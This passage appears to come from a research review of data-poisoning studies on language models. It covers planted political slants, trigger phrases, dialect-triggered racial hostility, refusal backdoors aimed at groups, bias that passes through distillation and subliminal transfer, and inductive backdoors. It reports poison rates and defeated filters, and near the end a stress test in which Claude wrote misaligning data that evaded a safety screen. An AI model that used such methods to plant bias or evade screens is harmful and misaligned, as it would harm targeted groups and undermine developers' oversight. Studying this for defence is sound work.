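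The attack also worked with fewer poisoned examples. With 52, 40% of the model's answers about Biden were negative, and with only 26, 26% were. The Alpaca data contained just seven examples that mentioned Biden, so even 26 poisoned ones outnumbered them. To test whether unslanted examples about Biden would weaken the attack, the researchers added some while keeping the poison at 0.5% of examples, or about 260. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5% when the unslanted examples equaled the poisoned ones in number, and to 13.0% when there were twice as many. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by adding unslanted examples, but would have to guess which subjects to cover.

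The slant hardly spread to related subjects. When the poisoned data was negative about Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5% and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The poisoned data about OpenAI had a slightly larger effect on answers about DeepMind, a rival company, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%.

This is very different from what Chen and colleagues found. The ordinary examples that made up the other 99% of the training data can't fully explain the difference, because the slant in their experiment also spread when 98% of the data was ordinary. The content of the poison seems a better explanation. A thousand answers that apply conservative values to many questions about gender point to a general outlook, while criticism of one politician doesn't.

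A tester who asked about the targeted subject might notice the poisoning. GPT-4 rated the quality of the negatively poisoned model's answers about OpenAI at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the ordinary model. Its ratings of answers to general requests barely changed. ChatGPT wrote both the training and the test questions, so real users' questions might trigger the slant less often.

In one of the two defences Yan and colleagues tried, ChatGPT rated every training example for quality, and the researchers discarded those below a threshold. This largely removed the slant against Biden and the slants for and against OpenAI, but it also discarded more than four-fifths of the data. It worked less well on abortion and on the slant in favour of Biden. In the dataset poisoned to favour Biden, the share of poisoned examples rose from 1% to 1.14%, because the filter discarded ordinary examples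 at a slightly higher rate.

The other defence was an instruction to avoid bias, added to each question. It had almost no effect on the Alpaca model. In a small test on GPT-3.5, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

### Planted associations and planted mentions

Some related experiments test whether a name can change how a model labels text. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models with up to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from tasks such as judging the tone of a review or detecting abuse. They added between 20 and 400 examples containing a film character's name, the trigger, to make the models label any text with that name as positive or harmless.

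With 100 negative texts mislabelled as positive in its training data, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on. The rate was still 55.6% when the researchers used only correctly labelled examples, chosen because they looked negative, which a reviewer checking labels would not catch. This could matter if a platform used the model to moderate posts about a politician, because it might label hostile posts as harmless. But the experiment tested how the models labelled text and didn't measure opinions in text they wrote.

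Poisoners can also use preference data. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs in a public dataset so that it mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a short trigger phrase to the corresponding requests. They measured how much more often each of 22 models mentioned the target than a clean model did when the trigger was present.

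The results varied widely between models. Mentions of Trump rose by 96 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 47 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They rose by less than 2 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but by 84 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Some of this variation may be due to the choice of trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for Tesla on one Llama 3 model, the increase ranged from about 5 to 97 points. The benchmark counts only mentions, so an answer that condemns Trump scores the same as one that praises him.

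*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used preference data to give models a political slant. The researchers collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with American conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. A larger Llama model selected political posts, wrote a request to go with each and produced answers from both sides. Preference tuning then rewarded the answers from one side. This moved Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in the intended direction on the Political Compass and on a score assigned by GPT-4.

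This is weak evidence about low-dose poisoning, since every training pair carried the slant. The GPT-4 score was also based on only five prompts, one of which appears twice in the published list. A more useful side result is that training on unstructured text, without paired requests, did little to produce the intended slant. If that holds more widely, someone who posts opinions online would have less influence on a model than someone who can write its example answers.

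### Do the results hold on newer models?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the 6,000 questions on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on one topic again shifted answers on others.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. For each topic, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy and compared how strongly each neuron responded in the two. About 4% of neurons differed markedly whatever the training topic. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, its answers generally moved to the right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

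This suggests that the models have something like a shared left–right setting, which training on any one topic can change. Such a setting can't fully explain the spread, because freezing those neurons during training reduced it by only 20% on average. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to label every answer as left or right, with no neutral option, which may exaggerate small shifts.

Models can also learn intermediate positions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 towards several points between the progressive left and the conservative right. Fine-tuning worked well, and asking for an ideology in the prompt added little.

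Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) report the strongest recent test in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to questions about economics. One version of the answers leaned right, one leaned left and one was balanced. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. The right-leaning version moved the model to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice, and the left-leaning version moved it to the left.

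The design fixes several problems in the earlier work. Claude Opus 4 generated the answers, and the main judge was GPT-4.1, a model from a different company. Graham and colleagues also rescored the results with judges from three other providers and used multiple-choice tests that needed no judge. The balanced answers served as a control for the effect of training on economics itself. The shift also appeared in Gemma 3, a Google model, and persisted when the researchers mixed generic examples into the training data.

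Putting five of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-4.1 moved its answers in the same direction, but by much less. The model evidently already associates economic views with other political views, and fine-tuning strengthens the effect.

Not all of the change was ideological, though. In a separate test, leading questions tried to draw out extreme views, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity:

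| Model | Questions inviting hard-right views | Questions inviting hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training made the model more extreme by about the same amount on the hard-left and hard-right questions, which a consistent conservative outlook wouldn't produce. Perhaps fine-tuning on opinionated answers also made the model more likely to agree with leading questions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) likewise describes a Qwen2.5 model that occasionally gave radical answers after training but showed no clear shift to the left or right.

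These newer tests don't repeat the experiment on Biden, OpenAI and abortion, in which about 50 slanted examples among 52,000 had a large effect. The closest equivalent, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), trained 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to work a particular year, animal, place or name into poems or stories, rather than to express political views. The task itself triggered the behaviour, so no special phrase was needed.

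In the main test, which used poems, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average. With the most effective of 16 versions of the attack chosen for each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, which is the result Sun and colleagues emphasise. On unrelated tasks, the planted item appeared in only about 0.5% of outputs. Newer models can therefore still learn a narrow habit from very few examples, although inserting a country's name into a poem is much easier than arguing consistently against a politician.

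None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. The researchers also tested the slanted models without further post-training. A company that buys poisoned instruction data would usually apply preference tuning after training on it, and the experiments didn't measure how much of the slant would persist.

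## Experiments that plant racial stereotypes

In the political experiments, the trigger was a subject such as Joe Biden or abortion. A poisoner who wants a model to demean a group could use that group's way of writing as a less visible trigger. Abbas and colleagues tested this with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. More than 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026).

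### Hostile answers to one dialect

The poisoned examples paired requests in AAVE with hostile or stereotyped answers. They covered ten familiar stereotypes of Black Americans, including ones about intelligence, crime and family life, but the answers contained no slurs. Abbas and colleagues mixed these examples into Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 requests and answers. They used 4, 40 or 200 poisoned examples in training sets of about 4,000 (0.1%, 1% and 5%). They also added 50, 100 or 200 to the full 15,000 (0.33%, 0.66% and 1.31%).

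They trained four small models on these mixtures with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. All four models had already been through post-training, and they were not trained further after the poisoning.

The researchers then gave each model the same requests in AAVE and in Standard American English. They scored the answers with Detoxify, which estimates how toxic a text is. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives the scores below, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is for AAVE requests and the second is for Standard American English.

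| Poisoned examples (poison rate) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| 4 (0.1%) | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| 40 (1%) | 8.0 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| 50 (0.33%) | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
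| 100 (0.66%) | 4.4 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 200 (1.31%) | 66.1 / 7.4 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 20.0 / 0.5 |
| 200 (5%) | 23.8 / 11.5 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 14.5 / 4.9 |

Some of the increases are large, but the pattern is erratic. Two hundred poisoned examples raised the smaller Llama model's AAVE score to 66.1 when they made up 1.31% of the data, but to only 23.8 when they made up 5%. In the larger Llama model, the same 200 examples had no visible effect at 1.31% and a strong one at 5%. Four of the six poisoned versions of that larger model scored lower on AAVE requests than the clean version did. The table has a single figure for each condition, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the inconsistency. These scores don't support Abbas and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be more vulnerable. Only Mistral's AAVE scores rose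 fairly steadily with the number of poisoned examples.

Toxicity also rose for standard English. At the 5% rate, the smaller Llama model's score rose about 40-fold for AAVE and 38-fold for standard English, so AAVE requests still scored about twice as high, as they had before the poisoning. That looks more like a model that has become more toxic in general than like a trigger. A simple way to separate the two is to subtract one rise from the other:

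Dialect effect = (AAVE after − AAVE before) − (standard after − standard before)

In the eight runs with 200 poisoned examples, this difference ranges from −3.9 to 58.4 points. It is positive in seven of them, so the poison usually affected AAVE requests more, though in one of those seven the difference was only 0.1 points.

The October 2025 revision adds a Southern dialect and more model families. It reports that poisoning raised toxicity and stereotyping most consistently for AAVE, and that standard English scored lower but was "not immune". The first version described standard English as largely unaffected.

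### How a dialect can work as a trigger

AAVE differs from standard English partly in its grammar. Speakers can leave out forms of "to be", for example, or use "be" to mark something that happens regularly. Each word may be ordinary, so a filter for strange strings of characters would find nothing, but a language model can easily recognise the combination. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in both dialects and trained a simple classifier to identify the dialect from a model's internal state. The classifier was right 99.0% of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 99.9% for one with 3 billion. Its accuracy was still at least 86% for every model when Yang fed in the text one character at a time, so the signal doesn't depend only on how unusual spellings split into tokens.

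If nearly all the AAVE requests in the poisoned training data have hostile answers and nearly all the standard English ones have helpful answers, the model can reduce its loss by linking the dialect to hostility, without learning anything about the subject of the request. The classifier results show that the models have the information they need to make this link, but not that the poisoned models used it.

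AAVE's rarity in training data probably helps the poisoner. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets are in the dialect. At those rates, Dolly's 15,000 examples would include between 1 and 27 in AAVE, and 50 poisoned ones would outnumber them. Training on more AAVE requests with harmless answers might weaken the effect, as training on unslanted examples about Biden did for Yan and colleagues.

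When the trigger is a dialect, everyone who writes in it sets off the planted behaviour by using the chatbot normally, whereas a secret code word can be used only by someone who knows it. The model then insults these users when they ask for help. They have no reason to suspect that their grammar is the cause, and testers who write in standard English may never see the problem. *Poison with Style* describes a similar attack that makes a model write insecure code for programmers who habitually code in a certain style.

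### Do the scores measure hostility?

Toxicity detectors tend to rate AAVE as more toxic than standard English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) warns that this leads platforms to suppress posts by Black authors more often than posts by others. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that a classifier was more likely to label tweets in AAVE as toxic.

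This could distort the comparison between clean and poisoned models. Wu and colleagues found that six unpoisoned models were more likely to continue a text in standard English than in AAVE, even when the text so far was in AAVE. If the planted answers contained dialect, the poisoned models would have learned to answer in it too, and Detoxify might have scored their answers higher for the dialect alone. That could explain a rise of a few points, but is less likely to explain a rise from 0.6 to 66.1. Translating the answers into standard English before scoring them would have tested this, as would asking speakers of the dialect to read them.

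Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each request and answer, identify any of the ten stereotypes the answer reflected, and rate the answer's bias against Black people from 1 to 5. For the larger Llama model at the 5% poison rate, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72% of answers to AAVE requests and gave an average rating of 3.6. The researchers conclude that toxicity scores miss much of the harm, because GPT-4o found stereotypes even in answers from models whose Detoxify scores had barely changed.

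The judge's results for the other two model families make that conclusion less secure:

| Poisoned examples (poison rate) | Qwen2.5: answers with stereotypes | Mistral: answers with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.1%) | 34% | 36% |
| 40 (1%) | 40% | 44% |
| 50 (0.33%) | 38% | 34% |
| 100 (0.66%) | 32% | 50% |
| 200 (1.31%) | 38% | 42% |
| 200 (5%) | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4o would probably have found stereotypes in about a third of a clean model's answers too. That would explain why it found them in a third of a model's answers after training with only four poisoned examples among some 4,000, and why 50 times as many poisoned examples added almost nothing. Readers can't check this, because the first version gives no judge score for the clean Qwen and Mistral models or for answers to prompts in standard English. Every percentage is an even number, which suggests that GPT-4o scored only 50 answers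 per condition. With so few answers, differences of 10 points can easily arise by chance.

The judge, GPT-4o, may be biased as well. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, on short texts with identical content in both dialects. Eighteen labelled the AAVE version toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points, and all 19 labelled it angry more often, by 15 points. As the judge, GPT-4o was shown the user's request along with the answer, so the dialect of the request could have affected its judgement even when the answer was in standard English.

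### The missing controls

Each training set in the first version consisted of ordinary Dolly examples and poison. Two other kinds of training set would have made the results much easier to interpret. One would pair the AAVE requests with harmless answers, to measure how much of the change comes from the dialect and its style. The other would pair requests in standard English with the hostile answers, to test whether hostile answers make a model hostile to everyone or only to people who write like those in the poisoned examples. The Southern dialect in the revised version helps a little because it tests whether another non-standard variety has the same effect, but its requests also came with hostile answers.

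*Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a small experiment published on the forum LessWrong, makes something close to the second comparison, but with bad medical advice in place of stereotypes. It used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-4o scored how harmful the answers to various everyday questions were. The original model's answers scored about the same whether the questions were in standard English or AAVE. A version trained on bad advice in response to standard English requests gave less harmful answers, on average, to most test questions when they were written in AAVE, so the harmful behaviour had become partly tied to standard English.

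The experimenter then trained the model on about 7,000 examples, half of them AAVE requests with harmful answers and half standard English requests with harmless ones. All the answers were in standard English. For every test question, the resulting model gave more harmful answers to the AAVE version than to the standard English version, though it also gave harmful answers to some standard English questions.

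This is better evidence that a dialect can work as a trigger, because the planted answers contained no dialect for a judge to penalise. GPT-4o had also scored the original model's answers about equally for both dialects, so it doesn't seem to have marked answers down because of the question's dialect. But the experiment tested few questions, with ten answers to each, and half of its training data was poisoned. It therefore gives little evidence of what 40 poisoned examples in 4,000 would do, and no direct evidence about stereotypes.

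### Prejudice that nobody planted

Even without poisoning, all four models that Abbas and colleagues tested scored higher for toxicity on AAVE requests. The larger Llama model scored 5.3 on those requests and 0.8 on the others. Errors in the toxicity detector may explain some of the gap, but other research has found prejudice against the dialect in models that had not been deliberately poisoned.

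The best-known study is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed models texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or standard English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgements about the writers. The models tended to match AAVE speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict AAVE speakers and to sentence them to death. When the question mentioned African Americans, the models' descriptions were more positive. This gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to avoid open racism without removing the associations behind it.

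Törnberg found the same contrast in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 models rated people with typically Black first names as more hireable than people with typically white ones, by 3 percentage points on average. But the models rated writers of AAVE texts 31 points less hireable than writers of the same texts in standard English. They were also 77 points less likely to call the tone of the AAVE texts professional, although that answer could simply describe how many employers see the dialect. The AAVE texts also got higher ratings for anger and toxicity, which are harder to explain this way.

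These gaps may be somewhat larger than if the models had judged each text alone. The models read batches of ten texts that mixed the two dialects, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that comparing texts in the two dialects increases the bias. There were also few dialect texts (15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages), and the AAVE versions were made by applying a list of grammatical features to standard English.

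A poisoner may therefore not need to teach a model a stereotype. The model often already associates the dialect with bad qualities, and the poison may only make it more likely to express that association. Consistent with this, Abbas and colleagues report that the clean Llama models refused requests designed to draw out racist content, but the poisoned ones answered them with slurs, often at the first attempt, even though the training data contained none. The models must have learned those words in pretraining.

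However, a general loss of safety training could produce the same result, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. The paper describes its clean models in one place as the original pretrained ones, but its results table lists 4,000 clean training examples for them. If the clean models weren't trained on Dolly, ordinary fine-tuning rather than the stereotypes might explain why the poisoned models stopped refusing. The paper's first version also doesn't count how often the slurs appeared.

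### Gender, ethnicity and other groups

There is less evidence on planted stereotypes than on planted facts. It depends heavily on one set of small models and includes no pretraining experiments like those on vaccines or mountains. There seem to be no controlled poisoning experiments on religion or nationality. A few cover gender and ethnicity, but they measure something narrower than what a chatbot writes about a group.

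Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned film reviews so that programs would associate strong male actors with negative sentiment. The bias carried over to paraphrased reviews and to words that weren't in the poisoned reviews, so the programs had learned more than a fixed phrase. But these programs only classified reviews as positive or negative, like the one in Wallace and colleagues' early experiment.

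Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made models refuse requests about one group. For the target "men", they paired ordinary requests about men with polite refusals. They paired the same requests about women or non-binary people with helpful answers, so that the model would learn to react to the group and not the subject. The other targets were the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 1,200 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000, four models refused about 88% to 91% of targeted requests on average, and only about 2% of unrelated ones. With 200 poisoned examples (2%), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still refused 68% of targeted requests.

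Al Mamun and colleagues further trained a poisoned Llama model on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, then asked it 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian and the same 100 from patients of other ethnicities. At a 1% poison rate, the model refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and very few of the others. This comparison is cleaner than the one between dialects because the prompts differed only in the stated ethnicity and a refusal is easy to recognise. The result also shows that the effect can survive further training. In another test, a poisoned model still refused 27% of requests about men after 150 training passes through 1,000 examples about cricket.

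A refusal doesn't attribute any trait to the patient, so the attack makes the model discriminate without planting a stereotype. The attacker also had more control over training than someone who posts text online. Al Mamun and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the added LoRA weights and uploads them for others to use, and in the main experiments they trained the model on the poisoned data for 100 epochs.

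They also tested a filter proposed by Wan and colleagues, which discards the training examples that a model finds hardest to predict. Discarding half of the data removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. This is probably because a model with safety training already produces refusals, so planted ones aren't unusually hard for it to predict. Racist answers should be much harder for such a model to predict, so the filter might catch more of them.

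## Bias passed on through innocent-looking or model-written data

Bias in ordinary-looking text is probably harder to filter out than racist abuse. Developers now take much of their post-training text from other models. If poisoned data had biased the model that wrote training answers for Olmo 3, for instance, the bias might have spread to Olmo 3.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Companies use distillation to make small, cheap models that imitate large ones.

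### An advertisement that reached the student

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether the effects of poisoning a teacher model's training data pass to its student model. In their main case, covert advertising, the poisoned answers did the requested task properly but also recommended an invented shopping company. The effect is easy to measure because a clean model never mentions a company that doesn't exist, though it bears on stereotypes only by analogy.

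The researchers trained the teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The attacker could add examples to this set, as a hired contractor might, but had no control over the student's training. The researchers then trained the student, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion, on the teacher's answers to 5,000 requests from ten other tasks. One version of the attack used 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the teacher's examples), all concerning one of the student's tasks, summarising product reviews. The other used 50 (0.5%), covering a range of the student's tasks.

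| Poisoned examples | Requests tested | Teacher's answers with the advertisement | Student's answers with the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, all from one task | The poisoned task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25, all from one task | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50, from many tasks | The student's training tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50, from many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

These are averages over three runs, and the gap between 69.4% and 76.9% is weak evidence by itself because results varied about as much between runs. But the student also had a higher rate than its teacher in three other pairings of models. When a Gemma teacher trained a student from the Qwen2 family, for example, the rate on the poisoned task was 55.6% for the teacher and 74.6% for the student.

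Chaudhari and colleagues report that distillation amplified the bias by up to 29 times. That figure comes from tasks new to both models, where 1.6% of a Qwen2 teacher's answers contained advertising, compared with 46.8% of its Gemma student's. The multiple is so large because the teacher's rate was so low, so the student's own rate on new tasks is more informative. It ranged from 32% to 47% across the experiments with 50 poisoned examples.

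The student probably advertised more often because its training data contained far more advertisements. If the teacher advertised in about 69% of its answers to the student's 5,000 requests, the student saw roughly

5,000 × 0.69 = 3,450 advertisements

while the teacher had seen 50 in 10,000 examples. The teacher's other examples also showed it many tasks without advertisements, so it had more reason to confine the habit to certain requests. A developer who knew that the original poison rate was 0.5% of examples would therefore badly underestimate how much poison reached the student.

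Organisational constraints kept the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, from testing propaganda or political narratives, so they used harmless substitutes. One attack made models set children's poems in the United States whatever the title, and another made them suggest meat dishes when summarising reviews of recipes. The US setting appeared in 76.0% of the teacher model's answers and 89.0% of the student model's, and the meat suggestions appeared in 46.8% and 72.4% respectively. In these tests the researchers trained all of the models' weights, so the result doesn't depend on LoRA.

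These habits resemble a stereotype more than the advertisement does, because the model has to express a theme in new words. A model that always made the criminal in a story a member of one ethnic group would have learned a similar habit. However, the transfer rates for a racial stereotype could be much lower, because safety training discourages demeaning a group but not writing poems about Texas.

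### Filters that missed the advertisement

Chaudhari and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on the poisoned answers, and none separated them from clean ones. The first used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so a filter that removed the least predictable examples would have removed clean ones first. But the same model wrote the poisoned answers and calculated the perplexity scores, and a model usually gives low perplexity scores to its own writing. The gap might have been smaller with another model.

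The researchers also tried existing detectors for toxicity, hurtful language and negative attitudes towards groups. A toxicity classifier found nothing in either set of answers, which is unsurprising for an advertisement. The same classifier might still catch a planted racial stereotype, which is much closer to what its developers designed it to find.

The third filter was a model judge that rated each example's bias from 1 to 10 without being told which bias to look for. It gave the poisoned examples about the same scores as clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving judges rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a summary of a review. This rule would probably have caught the advertisement, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

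### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The advertisement was at least visible in the student's training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer in which the data never mentions the planted trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) outlines the design:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
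2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A student trains on those lists, without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite, and may also answer in a playful, cat-loving tone. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

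Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, note that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. An outsider who generated number lists with one company's model would therefore be unlikely to influence another company's model. The risk is greater when a company uses its own model to write training data for another model with the same starting weights.

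Dilution also weakens the effect. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which transmission nearly disappeared once an unbiased teacher supplied 25% of the data. The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the phenomenon to LoRA in its title. In a variant of the experiment that used a trigger, Clarke and colleagues did get transmission when they trained all the weights of a small Gemma model, but it vanished with further training in most of those runs.

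### Reagan, Stalin and very short answers

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data and found that a preference could then pass between unrelated models. They instructed a teacher model to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while giving concise answers to the requests in the Alpaca dataset. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a model judge flagged as hinting at it. The remaining data looked like short, useful answers about temperatures, grammar and shopping lists.

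The teachers were Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1. The students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 mini and OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters. The matched controls trained on concise answers that the same teachers had written without being told to favour anything. Nearly every combination of teacher, student and target produced a preference for the target, while the controls showed almost no preference. The main exception was Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to adopt a Stalin-loving persona.

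To measure the preference, the researchers asked each student to name its favourite leader, religion or country, in 50 different wordings. They repeated the test after applying filters to the training data. These results are for data that Gemma 3 had written:

| Student | Target | Random 10% of data removed | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
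| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is the share of answers that named the target. The judge, GPT-5.1-mini, had information about the target, the method and what suspicious examples might look like, far more than a real developer would have, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A version without this information flagged 7.8% of clean ones, so the judge did little better than chance.

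Draganov and colleagues say that even the strongest defences reduced the effect only marginally. That understates how much paraphrasing helped. It lowered the rate in seven of the eight rows, including from 78% to 24% for Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini. Paraphrasing didn't remove the preference, but a developer might consider such a reduction worthwhile.

The individual percentages are also noisy, since each is based on about 50 answers. The researchers also calculated a broader score, which counted answers that named either the target or something similar. This score should never be lower than the narrow one, but for Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini the broader score was 64% and the narrow score was 78%. The two scores must have come from different sets of answers, and chance alone can evidently shift a result by about 14 points.

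The paper counts 11 defences, including a baseline that removed data at random. Five of them examined numerical representations of the text or used a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The classifier cut the rate for Stalin to 0% in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three preferences in place.

Nobody has identified what in the text passes on the preference. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the work, Draganov and colleagues recall readers' objection that the pro-Stalin answers kept returning to themes such as crushing dissent, so the text wasn't entirely unrelated to its target. But the preference remained after the informed judge had removed examples of this sort. The researchers suspect subtle patterns of wording and framing that many models learn to associate with the same people and institutions. The judge removed one pro-British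 answer that listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, but it may have missed weaker traces of this kind. When the researchers produced slanted text by adjusting a teacher's internal activity, the answers favoured the target much more openly but usually had less effect on students, which is hard to explain if obvious references transmit the preference.

These results came from training sets in which every example was poisoned. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their number. When half the examples were clean, the effect mostly disappeared. A contractor who supplied 1% of a dataset would therefore probably achieve little. The more plausible danger is that a developer asks one compromised model to write a whole dataset.

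### A persona assembled from harmless details

Phantom Transfer hides a preference in many answers that have no obvious connection with it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) instead used facts that together described one person. Its 90 questions and answers matched Hitler's biography, including details such as a taste in music, but no single answer was harmful or identified him. After training on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved badly on subjects the data hadn't covered (paper's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026).

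The likely explanation is that the model already knew the biography from pretraining. A single detail could fit many people, but all 90 together fit very few, and the model can easily predict all 90 answers by adopting the character of the person they describe. A poisoner therefore doesn't have to write any extremist opinions, because the model can fill them in from what it already knows about that person.

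In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to respond as though it were the 19th century, mentioning the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. They also trained a model on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year associated with the first film, the model took on the murderous goals of that film's robot, although the training data contained neither the year nor those goals.

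Betley and colleagues warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such effects. Draganov and colleagues tested this on the Hitler dataset, and a judge that knew about the attack flagged every poisoned example and only 0.07% of the clean ones. The test didn't measure how well a judge would do without knowing whose biography to look for, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

A language model can also search for innocent-looking poison by itself. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a screen similar to the ones the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts. An outsider normally couldn't practise against a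 company's private screen, and Anthropic has other defences besides this one. The experiment also aimed at general misalignment, not at an ideology or a prejudice. Still, the result weakens the assumption that text a screening model classifies as harmless will have harmless effects.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

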